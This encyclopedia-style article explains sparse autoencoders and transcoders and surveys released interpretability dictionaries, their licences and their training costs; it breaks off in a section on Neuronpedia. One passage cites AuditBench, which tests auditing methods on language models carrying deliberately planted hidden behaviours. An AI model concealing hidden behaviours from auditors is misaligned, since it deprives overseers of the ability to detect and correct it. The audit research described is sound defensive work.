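# Open and proprietary release of interpretability tools and trained feature dictionaries

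## What a feature dictionary is and what a release can contain

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside trained neural networks, mostly large language models. Developers train such a model on text and do not program it line by line, so nobody has a written account of how it reaches an answer. Researchers try to recover one from the model's internal numbers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes sparse dictionary learning as the most popular family of methods for breaking those numbers into parts without human-labelled data. It produces a feature dictionary, a large set of patterns that researchers use to describe a model's internal state.

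Dictionaries are expensive to train but cost almost nothing to copy, so it matters who has access to them. Google publishes a large collection, Gemma Scope, which anyone can download. Visitors to the website Neuronpedia can browse the features in these and other dictionaries. Goodfire, an interpretability company, put some of its dictionaries online and also offered access to them through a hosted service called Ember. Anthropic and OpenAI have kept the dictionaries for their own commercial models in-house. Commercial involvement could split the field's shared infrastructure, lock findings into products or fund tools that everyone reuses. The outcome depends a lot on what each of these parties has released, and a "release" can be anything from a paper to a working system on someone else's servers.

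### From activations to features

A language model reads text as tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, and passes it to the next layer. Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta published in December 2024, has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each activation, according to the model's configuration file on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model files. Researchers usually take activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its result.

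Reading a model's activations one number (or "neuron") at a time mostly fails because, as Sharkey and colleagues recount, single neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model can represent more features than its activations have numbers, as long as each feature is active only rarely. The model does this by assigning each feature a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap a little. A space of 8,192 dimensions has room for only 8,192 directions at exact right angles, but for many more at nearly right angles. Older techniques such as principal component analysis cannot find more directions than there are dimensions, so if the hypothesis is right, they miss most of the features.

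A feature here is one such direction, ideally one that corresponds to a concept or pattern a person can recognise. Many papers call it a latent instead, because "feature" has several other meanings in machine learning.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds them

The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, published in September 2024, gives the usual form. For an activation $x$ of $d$ numbers, the encoder computes

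$$h = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

and the decoder computes

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,h + b_{dec}.$$

Here $h$ is a list of $F$ numbers, one for each feature, and $F$ is usually much larger than $d$. The function $\sigma$ is in the simplest case a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature, and the columns together are the dictionary in the strict sense. Training adjusts the two matrices and the two bias vectors to make this loss small:

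$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|h\|_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds up the strengths of all active features, which pushes most of them to zero, and the constant $\beta$ sets the trade-off between the two terms. There are other ways to enforce sparsity. *TopK* SAEs keep the $k$ highest entries of $h$ and zero the rest. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) credits this approach to OpenAI's researchers and associates the penalty term with Anthropic's. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which zeroes every feature below a learned threshold.

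The usual summary of how sparse a dictionary turned out is its L0, the average number of features that are active at once. Over $N$ activations,

$$L_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|h(x_i)\|_0,$$

where $\|h\|_0$ counts the nonzero entries. A low L0 gives a reader fewer features to look at per token, generally at the price of a worse reconstruction. Many researchers believe it also gives features that are easier to understand, but Goodfire points out that L0 doesn't measure this directly, and Sharkey and colleagues doubt that sparsity is a good stand-in for it.

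Goodfire measures how much the reconstruction loses by putting $\hat{x}$ into the model in place of $x$ and seeing how much worse the model gets at predicting text. It expresses this as a fraction of the damage from setting the SAE's output to zero, so 0 is no damage and 1 is as bad as zeroing. The losses can be large. Sharkey and colleagues report that when OpenAI's researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. They also stress that the features depend on the training text. For example, SAEs trained on general web text tend to lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, which SAEs trained on chats have.

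A transcoder has the same two-layer structure and sparsity pressure as an SAE but a different target. An SAE is trained to reconstruct its input $x$. A transcoder is trained to predict the output $y$ of one of the model's components, typically the multilayer perceptron (MLP) inside a layer, from that component's input, so the first term of the loss becomes $\|y - \hat{y}\|_2^2$. It therefore approximates a step of the computation, whereas an SAE describes what is present at one point in the model. This is why researchers who trace which features gave rise to which others, as in the diagrams called attribution graphs, mostly use transcoders. A cross-layer transcoder predicts the outputs of all the model's MLPs together.

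### A worked example: one layer of Llama 3.3 70B

In January 2025 Goodfire published a dictionary for the residual stream at layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire reports an L0 of 121 for the dictionary and says the training activations came from running the model on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. The number of features can be calculated from the size of the file.

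The repository, Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*, has a single weights file of 4.3 GB. The numbers inside are in PyTorch's 32-bit format, which takes four bytes each. An SAE with $F$ features on activations of $d$ numbers has $2dF + F + d$ parameters: two matrices and two bias vectors. With $d = 8{,}192$ and $F = 65{,}536$, that gives:

- encoder matrix: 65,536 × 8,192 = 536,870,912
- decoder matrix: the same again
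- biases: 65,536 + 8,192 = 73,728
- total: 1,073,815,552 parameters, or 4,295,262,208 bytes at four bytes each

This comes to 4.3 GB, as expected. Any width between about 64,800 and 66,400 would also round to 4.3 GB, but Neuronpedia has a page for feature number 65,498 of this dictionary, which rules out the lower part of that range. Builders normally make the width a multiple of the activation's length, here 8,192, and the only multiple left is 8 × 8,192 = 65,536. Goodfire's companion dictionary for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B has the same width (16 × 4,096), according to *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026). The inference depends on the number format, because at two bytes per number the same file would hold twice as many features.

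For an average token, about 121 of the 65,536 features, or less than 0.2%, represent 8,192 numbers. The width is only an upper limit on the number of useful features, because training usually leaves some "dead" ones that never fire. Neuronpedia has no explanation for feature 44,875.

The dictionary for one layer has 1.07 billion parameters, more than the layer itself, which has roughly 0.86 billion going by Llama's configuration file. PaddleNLP's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct Files* lists the whole model as 30 files of 4.3 to 4.7 GB each, some 130 to 140 GB in all. Dictionaries of this width and format for all 80 layers would take about 344 GB.

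### The parts of a release

A release can include up to eight separable things: the base model's weights, the dictionary's weights, the training code, stored activations, feature labels, software for viewing and steering, hosted computing, and a written account of the method. Outsiders can make up for most missing items with work or money, but not for a missing base model.

A dictionary is of little use without its model, because the encoder needs the model's activations as input and steering requires putting altered activations back into the model. *Llama Scope* (2024), a paper on an open set of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, includes in its comparison of earlier work Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 34 million features, and OpenAI's for GPT-4, with up to 16 million. If either company published those files but kept the model closed, outsiders could measure the angles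 between features and read any labels included, but they could not find out which features a prompt activates. For some purposes, a close relative of the original model does seem to be similar enough. *AuditBench* (2026), a test of methods for finding hidden behaviours that researchers had planted in language models, applied Goodfire's layer-50 dictionary to its target models and gave an auditing agent a filtered selection from the 50 strongest features at each token. Users would have to check how well a dictionary still fits each time the model is changed in this way.

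If the base model is open but the dictionary's weights are missing, researchers can train their own dictionary. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) did this for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with 131,072 features per dictionary, 64 active at a time, and 500 million activations as training data. Researchers without the computing power or patience for this are limited to the dictionaries that have been released. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* used layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the grounds that no other layer had a public SAE. Other layers seem to have had them, though, since an earlier Neuronpedia update lists feature pages from a different group for seven layers of the same model. Published weights can also be incomplete. Goodfire removed what it calls toxic features before releasing its files.

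Users can look up features in a dictionary through an API, but they need its weights to train it further. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) trained a Llama Scope dictionary further on new text. In one comparison, the share of the activations' variance that the dictionary explained rose from 0.730 to 0.847, and the number of safety-related features it found in one dataset rose from 54,390 to 58,729. The adapted dictionary kept the original file format, so it could replace the old one without other changes.

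Training code saves other groups time. *Your LLM, Your Style* followed a public recipe called dictionary_learning and reported its settings in only a few lines. Without the code, a competent group can write its own from the paper, but it will have to guess at choices that papers often leave out, and its features will differ from the originals for reasons that are hard to trace.

Stored activations are the easiest part of a release to do without, because anyone with the base model and the training text can regenerate them. In its own training, Goodfire ran text through the model to collect the activations, shuffled them, and wrote them to disk. The files are also too large to share easily. At two bytes per number, one activation of Llama 3.3 70B takes 16 kilobytes, so 500 million would take about 8 terabytes. Missing training text is harder to replace. LMSYS-Chat-1M is public, but *Llama Scope*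 lists the training data of the first Gemma Scope as proprietary, and outsiders cannot regenerate exactly the same activations without it.

Training an SAE produces numbered features without labels. To label them, Goodfire collected passages on which each feature was active, at weak as well as strong levels, and asked Anthropic's model Claude what the passages had in common. It then scored each label by whether a language model could use it to tell a passage that activates the feature from one that does not. Goodfire found that the pipeline worked poorly for many of the most influential features, because these often activate on punctuation or special tokens and Claude described the token instead of the information stored there. *FADE* (2025), a study of how well labels match their features, likewise found that Neuronpedia's labels for one set of Gemma Scope dictionaries were uneven in quality.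 A researcher without labels can still compute with features, for example to find those that separate two sets of prompts, but cannot search a dictionary of 65,536 features for a term such as "deception".

Labels can be replaced, though making new ones takes work. Goodfire gives no labels on the page for its layer-50 dictionary and sends readers to Ember for them. Neuronpedia later generated its own, and a Gemini model wrote its label for feature 65,498, "material". Two sets of labels for the same dictionary may differ, so a paper that reports findings by label should identify whose labels it used.

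Viewing software shows a feature's label next to the passages that activate it, and steering software changes the feature while the model runs. The arithmetic of steering is short. Since the reconstruction is imperfect, the true activation is $x = \hat{x} + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is whatever the SAE failed to capture. The software replaces $h$ with an altered version $\tilde{h}$, decodes it, adds the same $\epsilon$ back, and lets the model carry on from

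$$\tilde{x} = W_{dec}\,\tilde{h} + b_{dec} + \epsilon.$$

A researcher who can program can write this in an afternoon, at least for a small model. The open library SAELens can load the dictionaries in Google's *Gemma Scope 2* with a few lines of code. People who can't program, or who want to look through a few hundred features quickly, depend much more on a ready-made interface.

The larger the model, the more hosted computing matters. *Your LLM, Your Style* reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama fits on a single H200, one of Nvidia's data-centre processors, and that smaller models take about 15 to 65 GB of memory. Many academics have no H200 and can use a hosted service instead, but they can do only what its owner supports. For instance, when Neuronpedia added the Goodfire dictionary, a batch request could contain up to four prompts of at most 256 tokens each, which is enough for trying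 out an idea but slow for a large experiment.

The weights are hard to use correctly without the written method. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) trained SAEs of five designs and lists what each one stores. The gated design has two vectors that the plain ReLU design lacks. Conventions differ even for basic parts such as the decoder's bias, which Goodfire adds at the end and *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* subtracts. A user who loads a file under the wrong convention gets plausible but meaningless numbers. Even without weights or code, a published method lets others apply the idea to models they have.

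### Licences and degrees of openness

A file that anyone can download may still come with conditions. Four kinds of terms cover most of what interpretability researchers use. The first is the MIT licence, a short, permissive licence common for research software. The second and third are Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* and Meta's *LLAMA 3.3 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2024), the licences for the model families with the best-known open dictionaries. The fourth is terms of service, which hosted services use instead of a licence.

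| Terms | What a user may do | Duties when passing copies on | How the permission can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT licence | Use, change, share and sell | Keep the copyright and licence notice | No termination clause |
| Gemma terms | Use, change and share, except for uses that Google prohibits | Bind recipients to the same restrictions, include the terms, mark changed files | Google may terminate for breach, and the user must then delete Gemma and its derivatives |
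| Llama 3.3 licence | Use, change and share within Meta's use policy; companies with over 700 million monthly users at release need Meta's permission | Include the licence, display "Built with Llama", begin the name of any model trained on Llama's outputs with "Llama" | Meta may terminate for breach; the licence also lapses for users who bring certain intellectual-property claims over Llama |
| Hosted access | Whatever the service offers and its terms allow | No files to pass on | The owner can change or close the service |

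In software, "open source" has a fairly settled meaning. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains a definition and a list of approved licences, which may not exclude any group of users or field of use. "Open weights" means only that the parameters can be downloaded, under whatever terms apply. Google made this distinction when it launched Gemma. Its *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024) describes "open models" as those with free access to the weights, with terms of use and redistribution that vary by model. Meta was less careful. Mark Zuckerberg presented Llama 2 as open source, but Fortune (2023) noted that its licence contained the 700-million-user clause, which is still in the 3.3 licence. The European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 3.3* entry states that the OSI does not recognise the licence and that Meta has not disclosed the training data.

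The looser usage of "open source" has carried over to dictionaries. Goodfire uses the term in the title of *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, and the model card describes the layer-50 dictionary as an open-source tool but applies the Llama 3.3 licence to it. Goodfire does the same for the 8B dictionary under the Llama 3.1 licence. The comparison in *Llama Scope* puts "Open Source" next to both Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. All of these dictionaries and models are open weights under restricted licences.

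For most academic work the difference is small, because university labs have far fewer than 700 million users and adding a notice to a repository takes little work. It matters more to a company that wants to build a dictionary into a product, and to anyone who needs to be sure that a permission will last. A permissive licence on the dictionary would not remove the problem, since running the dictionary requires the base model, whose terms still apply.

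It is less clear whether those terms cover a dictionary that someone else trained. Google's definition of a "Model Derivative" includes "works based on Gemma", which could plausibly cover an SAE trained on Gemma's activations. The definition also includes models made to perform similarly to Gemma, which an SAE is not. Goodfire avoided the question by releasing its SAE under Meta's licence, with a file name that begins with "Llama", as the naming rule would require.

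Some of the licensing may get simpler. Google announced in April 2026 that the newest Gemma models come under Apache 2.0, an OSI-approved permissive licence (*Gemma 4*, 2026). But Gemma Scope 2 is for Gemma 3, which stays under the older terms.

Hosted access to a model can have restrictive terms even when the license on its weights is permissive. In *GEMMA API. Important question*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a hobbyist posting as Dawid_M asked what he could build with Gemma 4 through an API key. The reply was that Google's API terms governed his use, because he had not downloaded the weights to run himself. Hosted access can also stop. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* introduced the layer-50 dictionary as something to explore through an API, but since February 2026 it has carried a notice that the demo and the API are deprecated. The dictionary is a separate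 download on Goodfire's Hugging Face page, and a researcher who has saved the 4.3 GB file can keep using it without the API.

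## Openly released feature dictionaries and what they cost to make

Most downloadable dictionaries come in suites, which are sets that one team trains with a single method across many layers of a model family. Google has released two, Gemma Scope in July 2024 and Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, and teams in China have built others for Llama and Qwen. The teams all used roughly the same production process.

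### Making a suite

To train a dictionary, a team first runs the model over a large amount of text and records its activations. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) used 4 to 16 billion tokens per dictionary, from the same mix of text Google had used to train the first Gemma models. They skipped the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. They also shuffled the activations in groups of about a million, because tokens from one document tend to produce similar activations and a training batch should be varied.

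The recorded activations take up far more space than the text. Each activation of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, so at four bytes per number, 8 billion activations from a single position in a single layer fill about 115 terabytes. Lieberum and colleagues put the total for all positions and layers of the 2B and 9B models at about 17 pebibytes (about 19 petabytes).

It may seem odd to keep all this when the model can produce it again. The reason is the relative cost of the two computations. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so running a 9-billion-parameter model over 8 billion tokens takes about

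$$2 \times (9 \times 10^9) \times (8 \times 10^9) \approx 1.4 \times 10^{20}$$

operations. Training an SAE takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, and an SAE with $F$ features on activations of $d$ numbers has about $2dF$ parameters. For $T$ tokens of training data the cost is therefore

$$C \approx 12\,d\,F\,T.$$

With $d = 3{,}584$, $F = 131{,}072$ and $T = 8 \times 10^9$, that gives $4.5 \times 10^{19}$ operations, about a third of the number needed to run the model. A team that reran the model for every dictionary would therefore use most of its computing power on the model. One run can supply activations for every layer, but only if the team stores them or trains all the dictionaries at the same time. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than regenerating them once. They add that generating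 activations on the fly becomes more attractive for a team that knows its exact training settings in advance. They did not know theirs, and they wanted to be able to retrain at will.

Training comes next, with a separate run for each position, width and level of sparsity. On eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, one batch of 4,096 activations took 45 milliseconds for the 131,072-feature dictionary in the example. Eight billion tokens make about 1.95 million batches, so the run would take about 24 hours. Each batch is 59 megabytes, so one run has to read about 1.3 gigabytes per second from disk. Because the team wanted many runs at once, it built servers that read the activations for one position once and fed them to several training jobs.

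To evaluate a dictionary, teams put its reconstructions into the model, as Goodfire did. Google reports the resulting increase in loss directly and calls it delta loss. Its second measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the reconstruction error relative to that of always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

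A whole suite has millions of features, and only a language model can label that many in reasonable time. Teams check the quality on samples. For *Llama Scope*, researchers at Fudan University and two Shanghai institutes gave GPT-4o the 20 passages that most strongly activated each of 768 features. GPT-4o described each feature and scored how consistent its passages were. The researchers also examined a subset of the features by hand and could not interpret about 10% of them.

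Some teams make their dictionaries easier to use before releasing them. The teams behind Llama Scope and Google's Gemma Scope scaled activations to a standard size during training, then adjusted the weights so that users can feed in raw activations. OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2, its small model from 2019, still require users to process the activations first. To test them, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had to subtract each activation's mean, normalise the result and subtract the decoder's bias before encoding, but could use the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope weights directly.

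### Gemma Scope

The first Gemma Scope has more than 400 SAEs, counting one per position and width. Google published each at several levels of sparsity, for a total of over 2,000. The 400 SAEs have more than 30 million features together, though Lieberum and colleagues expect many to overlap. The project took over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and stored about 20 PiB of activations.

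Most of the cost comes from covering every layer. Researchers had usually trained SAEs on large models at a single layer, which is enough for finding features but not for following a computation through the model. Google trained them at three positions in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. These dictionaries have from about 16,000 to about a million features, but only the 16,000 and 131,000 sizes are available throughout the 9B model. Google also released dictionaries for three layers each of the 27B model and the chat version of the 9B model, and one set of transcoders for the 2B model.

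The million-feature dictionaries have eight times as many features as the 131,000-feature ones, and Google trained them on twice as much text, so by the formula above each costs 16 times as much to make.

In the evaluation, reconstructions of the residual stream damaged the model's predictions more than reconstructions of attention or MLP outputs did, probably because everything later in the model depends on the residual stream. The dictionaries did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many languages. Lieberum and colleagues suspect the Europarl result is poor because the training text was mostly English. They also note that researchers have no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality, so good scores on delta loss and FVU don't guarantee that the features are useful.

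Google released the dictionaries under CC BY 4.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell them as long as they give credit. It released Gemma 2 itself under its own custom terms. Because Google owns both, its choice of licence largely settles whether the model's terms extend to Google's own dictionaries.

### Gemma Scope 2

The second release covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. Google says in its announcement that the project stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first, and trained over 1 trillion parameters. That much data would fill 5,500 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. The technical paper does not report total compute, so it has no equivalent to the GPT-3 comparison.

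Every layer of every model has 12 SAEs, covering the same three positions as before, two widths (16,000 and 256,000 features) and two target L0s (10 and 100). Each layer also has eight transcoders, and each of these 20 dictionaries has a second version for the chat model. Four layers in each model, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth, have a finer range of widths and sparsities. Users find the right file by its path. For example, the path Neuronpedia gives for *26-GEMMASCOPE-2-TRANSCODER-262K* ends in "layer_26_width_262k_l0_small_affine", which denotes a transcoder at layer 26 with 262,000 features, low L0 and an "affine" skip connection.

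That skip connection is one of several changes in method. An ordinary transcoder has to represent everything the MLP does through its features, including any part that is a plain linear function of the input. A skip-transcoder handles that part with a separate matrix:

$$\hat{y} = W_{dec}\,h + b_{dec} + W_{skip}\,x$$

This leaves the features to describe what is nonlinear. Google trained all its transcoders with and without the extra term, and reports that the term improves reconstruction for the same number of active features.

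Matryoshka training, named after the Russian nesting dolls, deals with a flaw of wide dictionaries. When training rewards only sparsity and accuracy, a general feature may break up into many narrow ones, or stop firing in cases that a narrow feature has taken over. A researcher who looks for a feature for cities may then find one that responds to most cities but, for no obvious reason, not to Paris. Matryoshka training asks the first features in the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. If $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, the reconstruction part of the loss becomes

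$$\sum_{m \in M} \|x - \hat{x}_{1:m}\|_2^2.$$

The group sizes $M$ are a design choice. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which used the same technique on its own SAEs, effectively set them to 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and all of the dictionary. The early features have to be broadly useful, and in Gemma Scope 2 they fire more often than later ones.

Google also changed its sparsity penalty, which now grows with the square of the distance from a target L0, so that dictionaries in different layers end up about equally sparse. Another penalty, on features that fire very often, removed every feature that had been active on more than 10% of tokens.

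The multi-layer dictionaries are Gemma Scope 2's largest addition. A model may build up one concept over several layers, in which case a separate dictionary for each layer would find only pieces of it. Gemma Scope 2 includes crosscoders, which read a feature from one layer and use it to reconstruct that layer and later ones, at the four selected layers of every model. Cross-layer transcoders, which cover all layers, are included only for the 270M and 1B models because they take so much compute. Each feature needs a separate output direction for its own layer and every later one, so a model with 26 layers has $26 \times 27 / 2 = 351$ pairs of layers to connect, compared with 26 for single-layer transcoders. To save time, Google started the multi-layer dictionaries from features of the finished single-layer ones, leaving out near-duplicates.

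For the chat versions, the team took user prompts from two public collections, generated answers with the chat models, and trained the existing dictionaries further on the results. The first Gemma Scope had only put chat formatting around ordinary documents.

The evaluation is limited for a release of this size. Interpretability was scored with nearly the same label test that Goodfire used, and features that seldom fire scored somewhat better. A higher L0 or a larger width improved reconstruction but had little effect on these scores, though the curves showing this are for the 1B model. In a comparison of attribution graphs, cross-layer transcoders needed fewer features than single-layer ones to account for the same share of influence on the output. That comparison uses a single prompt on the chat version of the 1B model. Anyone planning to rely on the 27B dictionaries would want to run their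 own checks. Google also lists as an open problem that SAEs introduce errors and miss features that wider SAEs find, and asks whether SAEs beat simpler methods on practical tasks.

### Suites for other models

Llama Scope came out a few months after the first Gemma Scope. It has 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, with widths of about 32,000 and 128,000 features. They cover four positions in each of the model's 32 layers: attention output, MLP output, residual stream and a transcoder. Llama Scope covers one model, while Google covered several, but it was trained on a public dataset, SlimPajama, and the team published its training and viewing software with the weights. Other groups can therefore repeat the whole process, which they can't do with either Google suite.

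Alibaba's Qwen Team released *Qwen-Scope* in May 2026. It covers seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series, with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. Two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. The paper lists 14 groups of dictionaries, each with one dictionary per layer, which comes to 544 in total. All are for the residual stream. The team trained them on Alibaba's in-house text data. Only the 27B dictionaries come from a chat model.

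A second suite for Qwen may fill some of these gaps. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for the chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B on FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset. For the two smaller models, they also covered attention and MLP outputs. Most of the team also works at Alibaba. They describe the suite as a release in the abstract, but in a footnote to the June paper they promise the code and weights "in the coming months".

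EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has also published dictionaries, along with a training library called sparsify and a 10-billion-token text sample that others can use to train their own. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) used both, with nearly all settings at their defaults, to train SAEs for Qwen3 0.6B and 4B. This was four months before the release of Qwen-Scope, which still has no SAEs for either model.

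| Suite | Models | Coverage | Terms | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries | GPT-2 | Includes layer 8 at 32K and 128K features | Downloadable weights | 2024 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, parts of 27B | Three positions in every layer of 2B and 9B; transcoders for 2B | CC BY 4.0 | July 2024 |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Three positions and a transcoder in every layer | "Open-source" | October 2024 |
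| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, base and chat | Three positions and transcoders in every layer; multi-layer models | CC BY 4.0 | December 2025 |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | Residual stream in every layer | "Open-source" | May 2026 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (He and colleagues) | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B, chat | Three positions in every layer of 1.7B and 4B; residual stream in layers 0–8 of 8B | Weights promised | June 2026 (paper) |

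"Open-source" in the table is the teams' own description, so anyone who wants to build on those files commercially should check the repository for a licence.

He and colleagues compare their suite with four earlier ones: Google's two, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope. None of the four earlier suites covers gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025. Smaller releases sometimes cover models that the big suites leave out. Goodfire released a dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, and Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* offers a Matryoshka dictionary with 131,000 features for layer 30 of Gemma 4 31B.

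The table leaves out quality because the published scores aren't comparable. Google's FVU divides the error by the activations' variance around their average. *Llama Scope* divides it by their total squared size, which is larger whenever the average isn't zero, so the same dictionary would look better by the second measure. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tested 44 released dictionaries the same way on Wikipedia text. At layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B, a 16,000-feature Gemma Scope dictionary with an L0 of 38 left 23% of the variance unexplained, and a 64,000-feature one with an L0 of 118 left 12%. The OpenAI dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 left 18% at 32,000 features and 15% at 128,000, with 32 features active in both cases. These figures give a sense of how much an analysis misses if it looks only at the features, but they don't rank the two teams' work, since some models' activations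 are harder to reconstruct than others.

### What a university group saves

For most projects, downloading Gemma Scope saves much less than the 20% of GPT-3's training compute that went into making it. At Google's speed, a group that needs one dictionary, at one layer, could train it in about a day on eight TPUv3 chips, which date from 2018. If 500 million tokens are enough, as they were for *Weights Read and Write Features* and *Your LLM, Your Style*, the training takes about an hour and a half. The group would still have to generate the activations and get the settings right, but many departments could do this.

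The shorter run is likely to make the smaller dictionary worse at rare concepts, which are often what safety researchers are looking for. A feature that fires once in 10 million tokens would come up about 50 times in 500 million tokens and 800 times in 8 billion, and it is hard to learn much from 50 examples.

The savings become large when a project needs many layers. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers with three positions each, so covering them all takes 126 dictionaries at a given width and sparsity. At 24 hours each for the 131,000 size, eight TPUv3 chips would need about 128 days. Google published about five sparsity levels on average, and training them all would take about 640 days. Newer chips would shorten this considerably, but the estimate leaves out failed runs and the search for good settings. Storage is easier to reduce. A group that copied Google's published settings wouldn't need to experiment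 much, so it could generate activations during training or store them for one position at a time in about 100 TiB.

A suite also helps researchers who need only one layer but don't know which. They can try several and keep the best, while a group training its own dictionaries would probably commit to one layer early on. When two groups use the same files, feature 6,159 at a given layer is the same feature in both papers. The Llama Scope team hoped for this when it called open dictionaries a possible "common language" for the field.

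The cost depends heavily on the size of the model. He and colleagues trained all their dictionaries on 14 Nvidia H20 processors. If they trained every combination of position, width and sparsity they describe, they made 336 dictionaries for the 28-layer Qwen3 1.7B alone. A well-equipped university lab could do something similar for a small model, but not easily for one with 27 billion parameters. Google and Alibaba are the only builders in the table to have covered every layer of a model that large.

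### Questions that need a new dictionary

A downloaded suite fixes several choices that a researcher might have wanted to make. The training text is the hardest to work around. If a researcher finds no feature for a concept in Gemma Scope, either Gemma doesn't represent the concept that way or the concept was too rare in Google's text. The researcher can't tell which from the files, but could by training a new dictionary on text rich in the concept. Anyone who works on languages other than English has particular reason to do this, given the results on Europarl. The length of the training passages is also fixed. The Llama Scope team trained on passages of up to 1,024 tokens, and when it tried documents of 8,192 tokens, the reconstruction error near the end was 12% higher than on the training data, which seems tolerable for most purposes.

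It is less clear whether dictionaries for base models are good enough for chat models. Lieberum and colleagues found that on the chat model's own answers, the base dictionaries of Gemma 2 9B raised the loss only slightly more than dictionaries trained on the chat model. But the chat dictionaries had a clearer advantage on the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). The team tentatively suggests that chat training mostly reweights existing features and adds some new ones that have little effect on the next token. If so, a researcher using a base dictionary would miss those new features, and the loss would not reveal the problem. Other researchers, He and colleagues, trained dictionaries on chat models because these are more representative of real-world use. Turning up one feature in their Qwen3 4B dictionary raised refusals of unsafe requests in one test set from 69% to 95%, and refusals of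 safe ones from 3% to 52%.

A dictionary's width affects which concepts have a feature. The 128,000-feature Llama Scope dictionary at layer 15 has a feature for Brexit, while the closest match in the 32,000-feature version is a general feature for historical movements. A study of how features divide as dictionaries grow therefore needs several widths at the same layer. Google planned for such studies at only one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and four layers of each Gemma 3 model. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can also produce different features. Gemma Scope 2 has repeat runs for just one combination of width and L0 at the selected layers, so elsewhere a user can't tell whether a feature would appear again in another run.

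Some projects need a type of dictionary that the suite doesn't include. Researchers who want attribution graphs for Qwen would normally use transcoders, and Qwen-Scope has none. Those who want to improve the training method have to train their own dictionaries, with the released ones as a baseline. Studying how features form during a model's training would require dictionaries for its intermediate versions, which none of the suites in the table provides.

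The base model a dictionary was trained on also becomes outdated. Google's newest open models are Gemma 4, but its *Gemma Scope* documentation offers tools for Gemma 3 and the original release for Gemma 2. Gemma Scope 2 came out about nine months after Gemma 3, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs". For now, researchers studying Gemma 4 31B can use Chanin's ready-made dictionary for layer 30, but would have to train others for the rest of the model.

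## Shared platforms and libraries

A researcher who downloads Chanin's dictionary still needs software to run Gemma 4 and find the passages that activate each feature. Several free projects provide this. The best known is probably Neuronpedia, which combines a public database of features with tools for testing and steering them. A small organisation called Decode Research runs it.

### How a feature gets onto Neuronpedia

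Feature 82,294 is one of about 131,000 in the Llama Scope dictionary for layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B. Its label on Neuronpedia is "references to API endpoints and related programming elements". In its README, the instructions that accompany the code, Decode Research explains how to create a Neuronpedia page for a feature like this from a weights file. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, has a copy of the README from April 2026.

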